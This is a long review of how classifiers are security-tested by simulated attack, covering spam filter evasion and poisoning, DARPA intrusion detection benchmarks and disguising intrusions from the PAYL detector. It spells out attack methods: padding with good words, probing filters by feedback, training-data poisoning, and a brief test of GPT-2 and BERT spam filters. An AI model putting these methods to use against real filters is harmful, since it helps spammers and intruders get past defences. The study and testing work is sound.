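# Testing the Security of Classifiers by Simulated Attack: From Application-Specific Tests to a General Procedure

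## Why ordinary accuracy tests fail when someone is trying to fool the classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class. In security work, it usually sorts inputs such as emails, login attempts or network traffic into two classes, legitimate and malicious. Most classifiers learn from past inputs that a designer has collected and labeled. A learning algorithm looks for the rule that best separates the two classes. The rule uses features, which are measured properties of an input, such as whether an email contains a given word.

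Designers normally judge a classifier by its error rates on past data that it did not train on. This is sensible for a program that sorts news stories by topic, but much less so for a spam filter, because spammers know that filters exist and rewrite their messages to get past them. Researchers in the field call such an attempt to mislead the classifier an attack, as distinct from the spam, intrusion or impersonation that the classifier is there to catch. Since the early 2000s they have tested classifiers by simulating attacks, at first with a separate improvised test for each system. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) proposed a general procedure to replace these tests.

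### Three systems that people try to fool

The simplest spam filters weigh words. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) counted how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and used the counts to estimate the probability that an email containing the word is spam. In his mail, "sexy" had a probability of 0.99, while "though" and "tonight" were evidence that an email was legitimate. For each new email, his filter combines the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5. If P is the product of the fifteen probabilities p, and Q is the product of the fifteen values 1 − p, the email's spam probability is P / (P + Q), and the filter classifies anything above 0.9 as spam. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, in which each word contributes ln(p / (1 − p)). A word at 0.99 adds about 4.6, a word at 0.01 subtracts the same amount, and the 0.9 threshold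 corresponds to a total of about 2.2. A spammer who knows some words that are common in legitimate email can therefore use them to cancel the words that suggest spam.

A biometric system checks whether people are who they claim to be. When a user enrols, the system stores a template, a reference record of the user's face or fingerprint. Later the user claims an identity and presents the same trait again, and a matcher scores how closely the new reading resembles the template. If the score clears a threshold, the system accepts the claim. *An Introduction to Biometric Recognition* (Jain, Ross and Prabhakar, 2004) lists buildings, laptops and cash machines among the things that such systems protect. The obvious attack is spoofing, in which an impostor holds up a photograph of the user's face or presses a fake "gummy" finger on the sensor.

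An intrusion detector watches network traffic for break-in attempts. Some detectors compare traffic with signatures of known intrusions, so they miss new ones. Others build a statistical model of normal traffic and raise an alarm when traffic departs from it. *Anomalous Payload-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Wang and Stolfo, 2004) describes a detector of the second kind, PAYL, which records how often each of the 256 byte values occurs in traffic to a given machine and port, and how much those frequencies vary. It then measures how far new traffic is from that profile. Such a detector usually learns from unlabelled traffic collected during operation, so anyone who can send packets to the network can influence what it treats as normal.

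### Counting the errors

A false positive is a legitimate input that the classifier labels malicious, and a false negative is a malicious input that it lets through. In biometrics, the false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts (false negatives, in the terms used here), and the genuine acceptance rate is the share of honest attempts that it accepts.

The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Graham thought that for most users losing a legitimate email is an order of magnitude worse than receiving a spam. Nearly every classifier has a threshold that can be adjusted to make one error rarer and the other more common, so a single accuracy figure doesn't show which balance was chosen. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate (the share of malicious inputs caught) against the false positive rate for every setting of the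 threshold. The area under the whole curve is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for one that guesses at random.

For a spam filter most of that curve is irrelevant, since nobody would keep a filter that blocked a third of their legitimate mail. Biggio and colleagues therefore measure only the part where the false positive rate is at most 10%:

AUC10% = ∫ TP(FP) dFP, for FP from 0 to 0.1

Here TP(FP) is the true positive rate when the false positive rate is FP. The largest possible score is 0.1, and random guessing scores 0.005. A filter that caught 90% of spam at every false positive rate in the range would score 0.09.

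Low error rates can mislead even when nobody is trying to fool the classifier. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, point out that normal events vastly outnumber intrusions, so a false alarm rate of 0.001 may still overwhelm the operator with false alarms. If a million events include ten intrusions, that rate produces about a thousand false alarms, so even if the detector catches all ten intrusions, about 99% of its alarms will be false.

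### What cross-validation assumes

Performance evaluation means estimating these error rates on data similar to the data the classifier will process in use. The usual method is k-fold cross-validation. The designer splits the collected data into k equal parts, trains the classifier on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The estimate is the average of the k results. Because each input is tested only when it has been left out of training, a classifier that has merely memorised its training examples will score badly.

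Using average test accuracy to predict performance in use relies on the stationarity assumption, which says that data met in use follow the same distribution as data collected during design. With X for the features and Y for the class, the joint distribution p(X, Y) is the same in both places. Cross-validation cannot check this assumption because it splits the collected data into parts, so the test part resembles the training part by construction, even if the data met in use are different.

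Suppose a filter adds up word weights and labels an email spam if the total is 2 or more. "Refinance" counts +3, "free" +2, "click" +1, "tonight" −1 and "meeting" −2. Unknown words count 0. The designer cross-validates the filter on 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. It catches 495 of the spam emails and blocks one legitimate email, for an accuracy of 99.4%.

A typical spam contains "refinance", "free" and "click", and has a total score of 6. The spammer then writes "refin.ance", a string that was not in the filter's training emails, and the score drops to 3. Adding a closing line with the words "meeting" and "tonight" lowers it to 0, and the email reaches the inbox. If the same three changes work on 400 of the 495 spams that the filter used to catch, it now catches 95 out of 500, or 19%, and its accuracy falls to 59.4%. The false positive rate stays the same because legitimate mail has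 not changed. If the designer reran the cross-validation on the old emails, the measured accuracy would still be 99.4%.

Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* reported catching 99.5% of spam with less than 0.03% false positives. Such figures don't show how well a filter would work against spammers who knew exactly how it worked, a question Graham had raised in an earlier essay. Cárdenas and Baras make the point with a joke they credit to the website taint.org: Reuters-21578, a collection of news stories long used to compare text classifiers, "never tried to evade your classifier".

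### Drift and attack

Data also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the classifier. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* followed the vocabulary of one spam archive through 2002 and found terms that came and went. Words such as "nigeria" and "assistance" had been poor predictors of spam until a money-transfer scam became popular. "Christmas" surged late in the year. In April 2003, sellers of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted" flooded inboxes briefly, and then the campaign's vocabulary lost most of its predictive value. The proportion of spam changes too. In a month of mail logged by another researcher, it ranged from 32% to 90% of a day's messages.

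All of this is drift, and it breaks the stationarity assumption just as an attack does. But a scam would have become popular whether or not anyone ran a filter, while Fawcett also describes changes that spammers made in response to filters. Once filters scanned message bodies for particular words, spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or put meaningless formatting codes in the middle of words. Some filters then stripped out the stray punctuation and counted it as further evidence of spam. Spammers also padded their messages with common English words to mislead filters that assign weights to words.

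Drift may or may not affect a classifier's weak points, but an attacker looks for them. A designer worried about drift can train on older mail and test on newer mail, which gives a fair idea of how quickly a filter becomes outdated. This test reveals little about attacks, because any tricks in the newer mail were aimed at the filters of its day, and nobody has yet had a reason to target the new one. Biggio and colleagues add that tests for drift measure how quickly a classifier recovers after a change, while tests for attacks are meant to find the damaging ones before the classifier goes into service.

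Retraining is a good answer to drift, but it did not end the contest with spammers, if Zdziarski (2008) is right. In 2002 Graham was hopeful that a filter that learns from each user's mail would notice a new misspelling and soon treat it as stronger evidence of spam than the original word. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, Zdziarski recalled that most people in the field had expected statistical filters to fight the battle for them, and complained that filtering had instead slid back into a cat and mouse game. Retraining also gives the attacker a new opening, because the filter learns partly from the attacker's own messages.

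### Kinds of attack

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, classify attacks along three axes. On the first, influence, an exploratory attack changes only the inputs to the trained classifier, as when a spammer misspells a word, while a causative attack tampers with the training data. Their example of a causative attack is a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur cannot distinguish the two messages. If it retrains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, the pitch is more likely to get through.

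The second axis is the kind of security violation. An attack on integrity gets malicious inputs through as false negatives, as in all the evasions described so far. An attack on availability makes the system useless to its users, usually through false positives. For example, an attacker might send emails containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words. Once the filter has trained on these as spam, it starts to block legitimate mail, and the user may switch it off. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added a third kind to the original scheme, an attack on privacy, which uses the classifier's responses to extract confidential information, such as details of its training data.

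The third axis in Barreno and colleagues' scheme is specificity. It ranges from targeted attacks, such as an impostor's attempt to pass as one particular account holder, to indiscriminate ones, such as a spammer's attempt to get plenty of messages through, no matter which.

The axes vary independently, so the original scheme has eight classes of attack, and adding privacy makes twelve. Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory attacks on the availability of learning systems, and suspected that an attacker who cannot alter the training data has easier ways to cause a breakdown.

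An attack's position on these axes determines how to simulate it and what to measure. The tester simulates an exploratory attack by altering only the test data, and a causative attack by altering the training data and retraining the classifier. Integrity attacks increase false negatives, while availability attacks mostly increase false positives. The attack's specificity determines whether to average results over all malicious inputs or track a single one.

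### What security evaluation measures

Security evaluation estimates how far a classifier's performance falls when someone tries to mislead it. The tester simulates a specific attack and measures the damage before a real attack occurs, a practice known in security as what-if analysis. To do this, the tester must state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and Cárdenas and Baras developed their own framework for doing so.

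The result can separate classifiers that performance evaluation cannot tell apart. Suppose the designer in the invented example has a second filter, also 99.4% accurate in cross-validation, in which no word counts for more than half a point either way. The typical spam again totals 6, this time because it contains twelve mildly suspicious words. Three changes reduce the score to 4.5, which the second filter still catches. The spammer needs nine changes to get below 2, and those may remove most of the sales pitch. The second filter is therefore plainly better under this attack, although the designer has no reason to prefer it based on past mail.

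A simulated attack measures how well a spam filter would perform if spammers changed three words, or nine, but not how likely they are to do so. Biggio and colleagues argue that nobody can predict how many attacks a classifier will face in use, or what kinds. The designer has to choose which attacks to simulate, and for years researchers made that choice separately for each system they tested.

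## Testing spam filters one attack at a time

According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025), most earlier tests of spam filters simulated the same attack, in which the spammer leaves the sales pitch unchanged and adds innocent words to it. The invented spammer did this with "meeting" and "tonight". When researchers tested this attack on filters that weigh words between 2004 and 2008, the share of spam that got through ranged from 0.04% to practically all of it.

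Graham had doubted from the start that adding good words to spam would work. In late 2002 he argued that neutral words don't help a spammer, who needs words that are unusually common in one person's legitimate mail, such as friends' names or work jargon. Those words differ between recipients, and a spammer can't know them. By August 2003 spammers were trying to add good words anyway, and Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. But that result came from one mailbox and covered only the words that spammers had happened to try.

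### Random words, with and without feedback

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source filter POPFile, attacked his own program, presented the results at a conference in January 2004, and later summarised them in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). He first added random words to a short spam, as a spammer who knew nothing about the recipient might. POPFile delivered 0.04% of the altered messages. Most dictionary words hardly ever occur in legitimate email, and because spammers were already padding their messages with such words, a filter was more likely to have met them in spam.

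He then gave the simulated spammer feedback. Each test message contained a web bug, a remote image that alerts the sender when the recipient opens the email. He sent one user 10,000 spams with different random words and trained a second filter on which ones got through. This identified a small set of words that could get a spam past POPFile.

The words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". In *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a Python mailing list, Peters (2004) guessed that Graham-Cumming had been to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. The words were innocent for Graham-Cumming and hardly anyone else, much as Graham had predicted. Peters added that learning them took a lot of effort, and that he had occasionally seen an easier trick, in which the spammer replies to something the victim posted on a public list and quotes the whole post. The reply would almost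 certainly get through, but it would also annoy the potential customer.

In the same discussion, Graham-Cumming (2004) said that he had also tried uncommon words found on the web near his own email address, and that about 40% of them were "pure ham" (ham is legitimate mail). This worked less well than feedback but needed no test messages, so Graham overstated his point that spammers have no way of finding personal words. Blocking remote images defeats the web bug but doesn't stop a spammer from searching the web for these words.

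### Common words, and a rerun that came out differently

Later in 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tried a simpler way to improve on random words, one that requires no feedback or personal information. They took a list of common English words, which are more likely to occur in anyone's legitimate mail, removed those they thought looked like spam, and drew the padding from the rest.

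They tested two open-source filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. For training, they randomly picked 3,000 spams from SpamArchive.org and 3,000 legitimate emails from the SpamAssassin collection, both public archives. They trained SpamBayes on all of these and CRM114 only on the messages it got wrong, as its documentation recommended. They then altered a spam made up of a sender, a subject line, one sentence offering to erase spyware, and a link. For each of seven numbers of added words, from 10 to 400, they made 1,000 variants with words from a dictionary and another 1,000 with common words.

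CRM114 caught every variant, and adding common words even moved its typical score towards spam. SpamBayes did far worse. It scores each email from 0 to 1, and by default calls it spam above 0.9, legitimate up to 0.15, and "unsure" in between. With 100 dictionary words added, SpamBayes was unsure about 978 of the 1,000 variants and passed none as legitimate. With 400, it passed 858. It passed 943 with 100 common words and all 1,000 with 200.

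With 50 common words added, SpamBayes classified none of the spams as legitimate, although it was unsure about 984. Graham-Cumming nevertheless wrote in 2006 that 50 words were enough to get a spam past SpamBayes, and a 2007 review of such attacks also gave that figure. It is right only if "unsure" counts as a success for the spammer. That's defensible, since some email programs leave unsure messages in the inbox, but others put them in a separate folder.

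The result puzzled people on the SpamBayes developers' mailing list. SpamBayes also gives each word a spam score, and it ignores any word that scores between 0.4 and 0.6, where one would expect most common words to fall. Epler (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, looked up the 100 most common English words in his own filter's records and found few that were more than slight evidence of legitimate mail. "The", for example, had occurred in 1,886 spams and 1,101 legitimate emails. These are raw counts, so "the" would be neutral if he had trained the filter on 1.7 times as much spam as legitimate mail, but a neutral word still wouldn't help a spammer.

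In the same discussion, Pitt (2004) suspected that legitimate mail from a public archive contains many more common words than one person's inbox does. He also pointed out that the test spam had lost nearly all its headers, the routing information that every delivered email carries and that SpamBayes uses as evidence. Meyer (2004), a SpamBayes developer, shared the worry about headers. He also thought it unwise to train on every message, and he objected to taking spam and legitimate mail from different sources. (A filter trained that way may partly learn to tell the sources apart.) Finally, he found it hard to judge the effect of Wittel and Wu's removing spammy words from their list.

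Meyer then wrote a script to repeat the test, first with the same kind of public archives and then with his own mail. He trained the filter in three ways: on every message, on every message it didn't already score near 0 or 1, and only on mistakes and unsure messages. The table gives the results for 1,000 variants of the short spam with 100 common words added.

| Test of SpamBayes | Training mail | Trained on | Passed as legitimate | Unsure | Caught as spam |
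|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wittel and Wu | Public archives | Every message | 943 | 57 | 0 |
| Wittel and Wu | Public archives plus the original spam | Every message | 735 | 265 | 0 |
| Meyer | Public archives | Every message | 781 | 219 | 0 |
| Meyer | Public archives | All but extreme scores | 985 | 15 | 0 |
| Meyer | Public archives | Mistakes and unsure | 998 | 2 | 0 |
| Meyer | His own mail | Every message | 0 | 495 | 505 |
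| Meyer | His own mail | All but extreme scores | 0 | 281 | 719 |
| Meyer | His own mail | Mistakes and unsure | 0 | 220 | 780 |

The difference came almost entirely from the training mail. With the public archives, both alternatives to training on every message let more spam through, so Meyer's suspicion about the training method was wrong. Missing headers can't be the whole explanation either, since he used the same spam without headers throughout, and the filter stopped it when trained on his own mail.

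The headers may still have mattered in combination with the archives. When Meyer trained on public archives, the spam scored 0.928, 0.898 and 0.870 under the three methods before he added any words. Two of those scores are below 0.9, so SpamBayes already classified the message as unsure before the attack. When he trained on his own mail, the same message scored 0.988 or higher. Wittel and Wu's copy of SpamBayes had given it 1.0, but Meyer's rerun was not an exact copy of their test, because he used newer code and a fresh random sample of mail.

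I don't think the zeros in the lower rows show that the filter is secure. They come from one developer's mailbox and one spam, and padding still had an effect in those tests. With 300 common words added and training on every message, SpamBayes was unsure about 903 of the 1,000 variants.

How a filter counts words also matters. SpamBayes counts a word once per message, while POPFile counted every occurrence. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) took a real spam that POPFile had caught and added the word "one" to it 1,000 times. That copy of POPFile treated "one" as almost neutral, with a probability of 0.464 for spam and 0.536 for legitimate mail. Each occurrence therefore subtracted ln(0.536 / 0.464), or about 0.14, from the logarithm of the odds that the message was spam. The original message had odds of about 5,800 to 1, a logarithm of 8.7.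 A thousand repetitions subtracted more than 140, and POPFile classified the message as legitimate with near certainty. By the same arithmetic, 61 repetitions would have been enough to make the message more likely legitimate than spam.

Between 50% and 80% of the most common words counted towards legitimate mail for the long-time POPFile users examined, so a spammer could reach most of them by repeating one word. Limiting how many times a word counts in one message would stop this attack. It would not affect SpamBayes users.

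### Half a million Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek ran a much larger test in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They used mail that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, training on 500,000 messages and testing on 10,000 later messages received by different users. They trained one filter for everyone, so it could not rely on personal words like "Marriott".

Lowd and Meek compared two kinds of filter. Both add up word weights and compare the total with a threshold, like the invented filter. A naive Bayes filter sets each weight separately, based on how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. A maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression, adjusts all the weights together to separate the two classes as well as it can. When both thresholds were set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spams than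 the naive Bayes filter.

They measured the attack by the number of added words needed to get half of the currently blocked spam through. They rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 then gets that message past the filter, along with the half of blocked spam that scores lower. If the words on a spammer's list have an average weight of −0.01, the spammer needs 100 of them.

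The tests covered several kinds of spammer. Some had only public word lists to work from: a dictionary, frequency counts from English texts, or a list ranked by how much more common each word is in ordinary English than in a public spam archive. Others could send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them.

| How the spammer chooses words | Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
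|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | 0 | Never enough | Never enough |
| Words most frequent in English | 0 | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words frequent in English but rare in spam | 0 | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| First good words found by testing | 3,083 and 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| Best good words found by testing | 61,982 and 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

The ranges reflect four sources of English: Reuters news stories, written and spoken English from the British National Corpus, and old Usenet postings. Random dictionary words had a positive average weight, so adding more of them made a message look more like spam. The frequency ranking did well, but the best source for one filter was the worst for the other. With Reuters, the attack needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 735 against maximum entropy, while with Usenet it needed 257 and 149. A spammer would therefore have had to know which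 filter was in use to pick the best list.

To find good words by testing, the simulated spammer starts with one legitimate email and one spam, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie on either side of the threshold. The spammer then adds each dictionary word in turn to the version that the filter only just blocks. If the message now gets through, the word is good. To find the best words, the spammer then adds a spammy word together with each good one and sees which good words are strong enough to cancel it.

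Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the target. Lowd and Meek thought that 100,000 would be a reasonable number to send to get 10 million emails past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

The maximum entropy filter, the more accurate of the two, therefore looked more vulnerable to a spammer who can test it. The word it most associated with legitimate mail had a weight of −0.63, so adding that word moved the median blocked spam nearly two thirds of the way to being accepted. The strongest such word in the naive Bayes filter had a weight of only −0.13. Against spammers without feedback, naive Bayes was, if anything, the more vulnerable filter, because heavily weighted words are of little use to someone who can't find them. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights,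 attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat by testing than naive Bayes.

Lowd and Meek extrapolated the figures for spammers without feedback from typical word weights, without sending padded messages through the filter. Some of the word counts exceed the length of the lists they came from. The 10% false positive rate is also far higher than most people would accept, although part of it came from users' labelling mistakes. Lowd and Meek briefly tried 5% and found the filters more vulnerable, so spammers may need fewer words than the table suggests to get past a filter cautious enough for real use.

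They did send padded messages through the filters when they tested a defence. Adding up to 100 words to each spam message, taken from lists found by testing, cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% or 87% for naive Bayes, depending on the list, and by over 99% for maximum entropy. After they retrained the filters on padded spam, both blocked about as much as before. As they noted, this defence assumes that the filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

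A block of unrelated words is a clue that an email is spam, so *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, 2007) tested an attack that added no words. A program replaced suspicious words with synonyms, or disguised a letter when it found no synonym. The paper tested the attack on three filters, using 100 spam emails with all headers removed except the subject line. The number that got through rose from 25 to 56 for DSPAM, a mainly Bayesian filter, but only from 15 to 23 for Gmail and from 25 to 32 for SpamAssassin. SpamAssassin also checks links against a list of known spam sites, and a single bad link could outweigh the evidence from the words. Testing only the part that weighs words would have made the attack look much stronger than it was against the whole program.

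### When the filter trains on the padding

All the tests so far simulate exploratory attacks. If the filter later trains on the same padding, the attack becomes causative and its effect is quite different.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, added 100 common English words to the body of every spam in a public collection, and two more to the subject line, in both the training and the test messages. Their naive Bayes filter caught 99.6% of spam before the attack and all of it afterwards, whereas in Wittel and Wu's test 100 common words got nearly every variant past SpamBayes. But the filter had learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, so it blocked more legitimate mail. The share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 85% to 67%. The collection had 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate emails, so the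 filter blocked roughly 87 legitimate emails before the attack and 235 after. In a version of the filter that discarded uninformative words, the number of blocked legitimate emails rose from about 28 to about 88.

Stern and colleagues doubted that spammers would pad their messages this way. The attack works only if most of the big senders take part, but each of them would get more mail delivered by leaving out the padding while the others kept using it. A filter already trained on plenty of clean mail would also change slowly.

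In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that a single attacker might be able to subvert a spam filter. They assumed an organisation that regularly retrains SpamBayes on everyone's incoming mail, and an attacker who can write anything in the body of an email but can't choose its headers. The filter trains on the attacker's messages, correctly labelled as spam. Each message contains tens of thousands of words, taken either from a dictionary or from the most frequent words in Usenet postings.

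Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. When they added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, to the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail in the Usenet version of the attack. They considered the filter unusable, which seems fair.

It may seem odd that 1% could do so much. SpamBayes computes a word's raw spam score as

P(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / (N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w))

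where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in training, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. Suppose a word occurs in 50 of the 5,000 legitimate emails and 5 of the 5,000 spams. Its score is 0.09, strong evidence that an email is legitimate. After the attack it occurs in 106 of 5,101 spams, and its score is 0.68. The attack messages are few, but every one of them contains the word, and most words occur in fewer than a hundred of anyone's legitimate emails.

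Although the attack uses few messages, it adds a lot of text. Nelson and colleagues point out that when attack emails made up 2% of messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as the original training set. An administrator who looked at message sizes would probably notice the attack.

They also simulated an attacker who wants to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid. With 300 attack messages and a training set of 5,000, guessing 30% of the target's words changed the target's classification in 60% of cases, though they tried only 20 targets. One of their defences tested how each new message affected the filter's accuracy before the filter was trained on it. This defence caught every message in the dictionary attacks without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spams they tried. It failed against the attacks on single emails, because these attacks do damage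 only when the target arrives.

Graham-Cumming's 2006 article describes a much less efficient causative attack. He attacked a naive Bayes filter that retrained itself on everything it classified. He filled its records with made-up eight-letter words, each in a separate spam, to dilute the weight of real spam words. The attack needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spams delivered, and he called it impractical.

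### Claims that followed the product

The companies selling filters were far more certain than the researchers. In 2006 Graham-Cumming compared their statements with what they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, whose filters were not Bayesian, said that added words could fool Bayesian filters, while Process Software and Graham, whose filters were Bayesian, said that they could not.

Process Software's *Common Spammer Tricks* gives two reasons why padding had "little (if any) success". Most dictionary words never appear in people's mail, and those that do are too well established as legitimate for the occasional spam to change that. Lowd and Meek's results support the first reason for random words, but spammers don't have to pick words at random. Nelson and colleagues' 101 messages are a counterexample to the second reason.

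The people who ran the tests also had a stake in the results. Graham-Cumming, who judged the attack "real, but either impractical or defeatable", had written a Bayesian filter, and Meyer worked on SpamBayes. To their credit, both published results that made their own programs look bad.

### A hundred words in three tests

The tests do agree on a few things. Random dictionary words failed against POPFile, CRM114 and both Hotmail filters, and worked only against SpamBayes, which had trained on mixed public archives. Words that are common in English but rare in spam work better, at least against a filter shared by many users. Feedback from the filter helps a spammer a great deal. Training on padded spam can largely undo an attack that relies on the same words, with some risk that the filter will misclassify legitimate mail.

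About a hundred added words got 94% of the variants of one short spam past SpamBayes in Wittel and Wu's test, half of all blocked spam past Lowd and Meek's naive Bayes filter, and nothing past Stern and colleagues' filter. These results don't show which filter was the most secure, because the tests measured different things. Wittel and Wu measured the share of variants of a single message that got through, Lowd and Meek extrapolated a word count from the filter's weights, and Stern and colleagues measured the share of spam caught by a filter that had already trained on the padding.

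The thresholds also differ. Lowd and Meek's filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, while the filter in Graham-Cumming's 2006 experiment blocked 0.06%. Wittel and Wu gave no false positive rate for SpamBayes, so their result can't be converted to the same setting. The filter, training mail, spam and word list also differed between most of these tests. If the researchers had at least varied the number of words at one agreed setting, as Biggio and colleagues did for a spam filter in 2014, readers could compare the resulting curves.

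Later work has fixed some of this. Hotoğlu and colleagues ran their attacks on six neural network filters and three public email collections, while most earlier researchers had used one collection. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, repeated the good word test on filters built from GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models. They picked the words by attacking a simpler classifier, placed them at different points in each spam, and found that both filters were still susceptible. But they cut every message to its first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), so anything they added to the end of a longer spam never reached the filter. If the filter caught such a message, it had not really been tested against the attack.

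## Testing intrusion detectors and biometric systems one attack at a time

The researchers who tested spam filters mostly chose their own mail, filter and attack. Intrusion detection started from a better position, because MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the same test on many detectors in 1998 and 1999. It did so for DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, which had paid for the detectors' development.

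### A shared benchmark of recorded intrusions

In *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, Haines, Rossey and Lippmann describe the 1999 round, which their laboratory ran. The evaluators built an isolated network to represent an Air Force base and wrote scripts that imitated hundreds of users browsing the web, sending email and editing documents. They launched more than 200 intrusions of 58 kinds and recorded five weeks of data. Developers used three weeks of the recordings to train or tune their detectors, and the other two were for testing. The training weeks contained only a few of the newly written intrusions, so the test showed how well detectors caught intrusions that weren't in the training data. The results were poor, and ten of the 58 kinds went completely undetected.

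McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, reviewed the published record, mainly of the 1998 round, and found many problems, chiefly with the background traffic. False alarms come from normal traffic, so artificial traffic gives a fair measure of them only if it sets off detectors about as often as real traffic does. Lincoln Laboratory said that its traffic resembled what it had observed at Air Force bases, but McHugh found no published check of this. Real networks also carry many malformed and odd-looking packets, and he saw no sign that the evaluators had considered including them in 1998.

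The artificial network also carried little traffic. It was supposed to represent a base with hundreds of workstations, but on the four days that McHugh checked, it carried between 9 and 51 kilobits per second. A university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500 kilobits per second. This matters because Lincoln Laboratory came to report false alarms per day instead of as a share of the traffic examined. A detector that raises ten false alarms a day at 50 kilobits per second might raise a hundred at 500.

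The mix of intrusions was also odd. The 1998 data contained 64 probes, in which an intruder only scans for weaknesses, and 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine, but McHugh wrote that probes were by far the most common type in practice. Nearly all the intrusions in the test data were aimed at a handful of machines, so a developer could have cut false alarms by ignoring the rest of the network, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this.

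Haines and colleagues themselves list several of the same limits, including the low traffic and the small number of target machines. Researchers still used the data. More than 160 sites had downloaded it by the time Haines and colleagues wrote, and the KDD Cup '99 dataset, another benchmark for intrusion detection, consists of processed traffic from the 1998 round, according to KDnuggets (2007).

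Even if Lincoln Laboratory had fixed everything on McHugh's list, the test would still have been a performance evaluation with unusually varied test data, because the intrusions were recorded and were the same for every detector. Some of the 1999 intrusions were "stealthy", meaning the evaluators had made them look like normal traffic, but nobody revised them after a detector caught them. A real intruder can find out which detector guards a network and change the intrusion to evade it.

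A recording also can't easily show what would happen if a detector responded to an intrusion by reconfiguring the network, as Haines and colleagues note. They therefore built LARIAT, a test system that runs live traffic. Its intrusions still follow scripts, so it doesn't simulate an intruder who adapts.

### Disguising an intrusion from PAYL

PAYL, the detector that learns how often each byte value occurs in normal traffic, shows how much this can matter. Wang and Stolfo tested it partly on the 1999 DARPA data and in one case reported nearly 100% accuracy on web traffic at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Two years later, another group tested it with an intrusion disguised specifically to get past it.

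The idea came from work on detectors that monitor a single computer. These record the sequence of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and raise an alarm when the sequence looks unfamiliar. In 2002 Wagner and Soto, and separately Tan and colleagues, showed that an intruder could get past such a detector with a mimicry attack, which inserts dummy calls until the sequence looks normal.

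Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006), in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, applied the idea to network traffic. PAYL gives each packet an anomaly score:

score = Σ |f̂(x) − f(x)| / (σ(x) + α)

The sum runs over all byte values x. f̂(x) is the frequency of x in the packet, f(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation of that frequency in normal packets of the same length, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose α is 0.001. A common letter that makes up 10% of a packet instead of the usual 8%, with a standard deviation of 2%, adds about 1 to the score. A byte value that never occurs in normal traffic has f(x) and σ(x) equal to 0, so it adds 10 if it makes up 1% of the packet. Web requests consist mainly of printable characters, while the code in an intrusion contains many unprintable ones, so an undisguised intrusion gets a very high score. A second version of PAYL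 counts pairs of adjacent bytes instead of single bytes.

The paper describes its attack scenario in more detail than most of the spam studies did. The attacker already controls a computer that communicates with the target, and can observe the normal traffic between them. The attacker also knows which detector guards the target and how it learns, so they can build an approximate copy of its profile. They don't have PAYL's training traffic or its exact threshold, but they have a rough idea of how many false alarms the detector's operator will tolerate. Fogla and colleagues argue that a defender can't count on keeping the choice of detector secret.

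They collected about 15 days of web traffic arriving at their department in November 2004. They trained PAYL on the first 14 days, about 4.4 million packets, and gave the simulated attacker the last day. This was probably more data than the attacker would have in the scenario, where it sees traffic from only one computer. But the attacker needed little data, since the copied profile settled after 8 to 40 packets, depending on the packet length and the version of PAYL.

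They used a single intrusion, which exploited a flaw in Windows Media Services. As a baseline, they disguised it with CLET, a public tool that pads an intrusion to bring its byte frequencies closer to those of normal traffic. With the threshold set to limit false positives to one normal packet in 10,000, both versions of PAYL would have detected even CLET's best attempt at all three packet lengths.

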